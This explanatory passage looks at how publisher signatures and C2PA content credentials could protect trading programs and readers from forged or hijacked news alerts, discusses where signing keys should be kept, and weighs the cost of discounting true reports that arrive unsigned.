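Signatures work best against impostors. A forger can copy the AP's layout and writing style but cannot produce its signature without its key. A trading program could reject any item attributed to the AP that lacked the signature, without judging whether the story was plausible, which avoids the weakness of filters that look only at the text. Few designers seem to have tried this. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified an item's origin and compared it with other outlets.

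People are harder to protect with provenance signals. Many followers of the "Walter Bloomberg" account, which spread the false tariff headline in April 2025, presumably knew that it did not belong to Bloomberg and followed it because it was fast.

A signature does not protect against a genuine publisher's mistakes, such as Bloomberg's invasion headline or the AP's report of Russian missiles in Poland. Signed copies of both stories would still pass every check after being withdrawn, because the signature stays valid. An app would have to look for a withdrawal notice separately.

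Publishing software that signs everything it sends out will also sign alerts released by accident. If an editor instead has to approve each crisis alert with a separate key, perhaps on a small device plugged into the computer, an accidental alert goes out unsigned, and clients' programs can refuse it. This step would have stopped Bloomberg's headline from reaching any client that checked signatures, but not the AP's report, which an editor had read and approved. It would also add a few seconds to every crisis alert.

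Where the signing key is kept also determines whether someone who hijacks an account can sign posts. If the AP had signed its tweets in 2013 with a key kept in the newsroom, out of the hackers' reach, the hoax tweet would have had no signature. If the social media software had held the key and signed for anyone who logged in, the hoax would have looked better authenticated than an ordinary tweet of the time.

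Provenance signals might have helped less in the Polish case of 2024, because the false mobilisation order went out on the news agency's own wire and an intruder might have reached a signing key kept on the same system. C2PA's programme for certifying software sets requirements for protecting keys, and each certificate records the security level the software met. A publisher can ask the certificate authority to revoke a stolen key's certificate, but traders may react before the revocation takes effect.

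### True reports without a signature

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. The standard is optional, and the coalition does not want a two-tier system in which people assume unsigned material is less reliable.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a report is false when more publishers sign their reports. In an invented example, 100 reports of attacks appear, 80 true and 20 false, and one false report carries a valid signature because a publisher made a mistake. If publishers sign 30 of the true reports, 50 true and 19 false reports remain unsigned, so an unsigned report still has a 72 percent chance of being true. Ignoring all the unsigned reports would then mean missing most of the real attacks. If publishers sign 76 of the true reports, only 4 true and 19 false reports remain unsigned, and the chance falls to 17 percent.

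Those last four reports matter more than their number suggests. They would tend to come from people who cannot sign their reports or are afraid to, such as a villager with an old phone, a tiny local newspaper, or a witness in occupied territory who has good reason not to attach an identity or location to a video. These people may also be the first to know about a crisis. As more big publishers sign, officials and trading programs will have better grounds for ignoring unsigned reports, and will be slower to believe these witnesses.

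A more careful rule would consider the report's claimed source. An unsigned video from an unknown resident is unverified, and someone should check it quickly, but an unsigned alert in the name of an agency that signs everything is probably fake. That inference holds only if the agency does sign everything, including the alert that an editor sends from a phone at three in the morning.
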